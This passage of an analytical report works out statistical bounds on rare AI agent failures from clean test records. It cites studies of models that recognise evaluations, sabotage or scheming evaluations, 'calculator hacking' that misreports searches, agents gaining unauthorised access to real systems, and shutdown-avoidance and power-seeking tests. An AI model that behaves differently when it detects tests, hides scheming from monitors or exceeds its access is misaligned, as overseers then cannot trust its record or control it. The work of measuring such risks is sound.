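An upper bound of 1.49% on q allows about 15,000 failing episodes in a million. By the rule of three, the number allowed is three times the number of episodes in deployment divided by the number in the test. The number of failing steps allowed depends on c, and for a million fifty-step episodes it ranges from about 15,000 to 745,000.

Correlation between episodes in deployment doesn't change the expected number of failures, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent. But it makes the actual number less predictable. If a faulty tool causes most of the failures, users may see none for months and then thousands in a day.

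| Target bound on q | Clean episodes needed | Steps, at 50 per episode | Failing episodes allowed in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49% | 200 | 10,000 | 14,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.5 million | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 3 million | 150 million | 1 |

A bound of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 independent clean episodes. If the task alone determines whether the agent fails, the tester needs about 30,000 different tasks.

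Some developers may want to show that an agent will probably not fail at all in deployment. For a 95% chance of no failure in D episodes, (1 − q)^D must be at least 0.95. Showing this with 95% confidence requires about 58D test episodes with no failures, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58. A deployment of a million episodes would therefore need a clean test of about 58 million.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures. If a billion people each ran ten episodes a day, there would be about ten failures daily. The paper uses importance sampling to estimate such probabilities. The tester runs an altered version of the model that fails more often, and weights each failure by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. If the altered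 model fails in 10% of runs, and the original is a million times less likely to produce each of those failures, the estimate for the original is one in ten million. The method covers chance variation in a model's responses to a fixed prompt, so the tester still has to know which prompts users will send.

### When users' tasks differ from the test's

Suppose that a share s of the episodes in use are of kinds that the test could never have included. In the worst case the agent fails at all of them, and the bound on q in use is

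(1 − s) × (bound from the test) + s.

With s = 1%, the 200 clean episodes support a bound of 2.5% instead of 1.49%. With 30,000 clean episodes, the bound would be 1.01%. Almost all of that 1.01% comes from the missing kinds, so further testing on the same pool of tasks would hardly lower it.

The problem is milder if the test pool has every kind of task but in the wrong proportions. If no kind is more than w times as common in use as in the test pool, q in use is at most w times q in the test. For w = 5, the bound on q in use from 200 clean episodes is 7.4%. A tester can't make this correction for kinds of task that are missing from the pool.

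Failure rates also depend on the test environment. Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs. Making the environments more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave tended to bring the rate of sabotage close to zero. A clean record in these modified tests would be weak evidence about the failure rate when users' instructions happen to contain such nudges.

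Building the test from real use can reduce the mismatch. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these responses with the rates after release. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases where the rate of some kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before, predicted it in seven.

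The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A larger sample would not have corrected the 21-fold error, because every additional conversation would have run in the same imperfect simulation.

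Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and services that change. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies, then asked a third model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. The third model chose the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs at first. After the simulator had access to aids such as the original conversation and the code as it stood at the time, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

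### Agents that recognise a test

Even a test with the right tasks can mislead if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the same study, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from traditional test suites as tests, relying mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It labelled only 5.12% of the conversations from the simulated deployment as tests, similar to the 5.38% for real conversations.

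Other models have this ability too. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

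Suppose an agent never fails when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share d of test episodes regardless of the task. Only N(1 − d) of the episodes resemble real use. If d is 99%, only two of the 200 clean episodes do, and the bound on q rises to 77.6%. If the agent recognises every test, the tests put no bound on q, however many steps the tester counts.

This is the worst case, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it while working. In tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. If only that share of the 200 episodes were uninformative, 146 would remain and the bound would be 2.0%. Models may recognise tests without writing it down, so the true share could be higher.

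Awareness of being tested may not affect a model's behaviour much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. It also cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. A tester with access to a model's internals could use such adjustments to check a clean record. Li and colleagues note that a model may also misbehave in a test because it thinks a simulated action has no consequences. Its record would then look worse than its behaviour in real use.

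### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test without failures can still contain near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to forecast failures in deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. For each test query, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request every time a tester tries it might still comply once in a million attempts.

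The most dangerous queries account for much of the risk in deployment, and a larger deployment will probably include worse queries than the test. Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

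Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has one above 10^−4. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two-thirds. The line therefore predicts that one query in 10,000 will exceed 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will exceed 10^−1.78, or 1.7%.

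In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries asking for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 such queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

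A second experiment used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with system prompts that gave the model different jobs. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad action. This second case is the one that matters for a clean record.

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can be far too low if a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. When they used the method on real user prompts labeled "toxic" to forecast the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose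 training the model so that its risk follows the line more closely. This training cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but its deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as its evaluation set.

The method is harder to apply to agents. A tester can compute the probability of one fixed sentence from a single pass through the model, but has to estimate an agent's chance of failing a task from repeated episodes. When Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, they drew at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries. For some substances, fewer than ten queries had produced a harmful response by then, so they drew 500 responses per query. In the running example, one clean run on each of 200 tasks gives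 200 estimates of zero, so there is no line to fit. If the tester can name the forbidden action in advance, they may be able to record the probability the model gave it at each step, even though the agent never took it.

### Clean counts in published reports

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage. A grading model flagged a few runs, but every flagged run that human reviewers checked was a false alarm.

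For n independent runs of L steps, this result would support a bound of 3/n on q, and a bound on p between 3/(nL) and 3/n. But the right value of n isn't obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the work, and an agent that refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it. If 400 of 1,000 runs ended in refusals, the bound on sabotage in the rest would be 0.5% instead of 0.3%. The model that played the user could also rewind a conversation and try again, which produced several branches with the same beginning. The scenarios combined a limited set of research aims and methods, so runs with the same aim may share causes.

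To check a bound, a reader would need the number of runs for each combination, how many ended in refusals, and the number of branches and steps in each, as well as how much sabotage the grader catches. Souly and colleagues relied on human review because, they note, it is hard to tune a grader without confirmed examples. Planted sabotage could supply those examples. Even then, the bound might not carry over to deployment, because the models could tell these scenarios from real use when asked.

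OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents covered many more runs. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions over five months, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour. If we take ten million as a low estimate and treat every run as independent, the bound on q for the most severe failures is 3 in 10 million. If the runs averaged 100 steps, the bound on p would lie between 3 in a billion and 3 in 10 million.

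However, the runs come from one company's employees, who presumably return to the same projects many times. If the project alone determined the outcome of each run and there were 1,000 projects, the bound on q would be 0.3%, or 10,000 times as high. To calculate a more reliable bound, outsiders would need OpenAI to disclose the number of projects, users and model versions, the steps per run, and how often the monitor catches planted cases of the highest severity. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is good evidence that it catches misbehaviour people notice but weaker evidence that it catches scheming a model tries to hide.

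A failure count depends on which episodes a company includes, as a nearly clean count from Anthropic shows. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had left out some transcripts with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

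If all runs were independent, six failing runs in 141,000 would give an upper limit of 0.0084% on q. Seven in 481 million would give 0.0000027%, about 3,000 times lower. But most of the additional transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity, so the second limit is weak evidence about an agent with internet access. The failures were also related, since four of the seven runs were repeats of one test and attacked the same target, and all seven came from tests that one outside partner had built. A reader would need the number of runs with working internet access, grouped by test and model, to check either limit.

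Readers can estimate c from reports that give both the number of failures and the number of failing runs. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is an average of 1.9 per failing run, though each reported action may have taken several steps. According to the institute's own report, which Willison quotes, the runs covered only two challenges, so they count as fewer than 122 independent trials of tasks in general.

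OpenAI's deployment study gives a bound that readers can check. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in 0.00286% or more of GPT-5.4's responses in ChatGPT. They examined about 700,000 responses after release and found none. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.00043%. Their bound is higher because they assumed that their audit would miss any kind that occurred fewer than ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new kinds and divided the 5% chance of error among them. A kind that occurs 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%.

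This bound is per response, so it corresponds to p. If the responses came mostly from different conversations, clustering within a conversation hardly affects the bound, and no estimate of c is needed. A developer could sample an agent's steps the same way, by judging one random step from each of many episodes. The weakest assumption is that the audit detects every kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times. The only evidence for this is one case, calculator hacking, which the audit would have detected before GPT-5.1's release.
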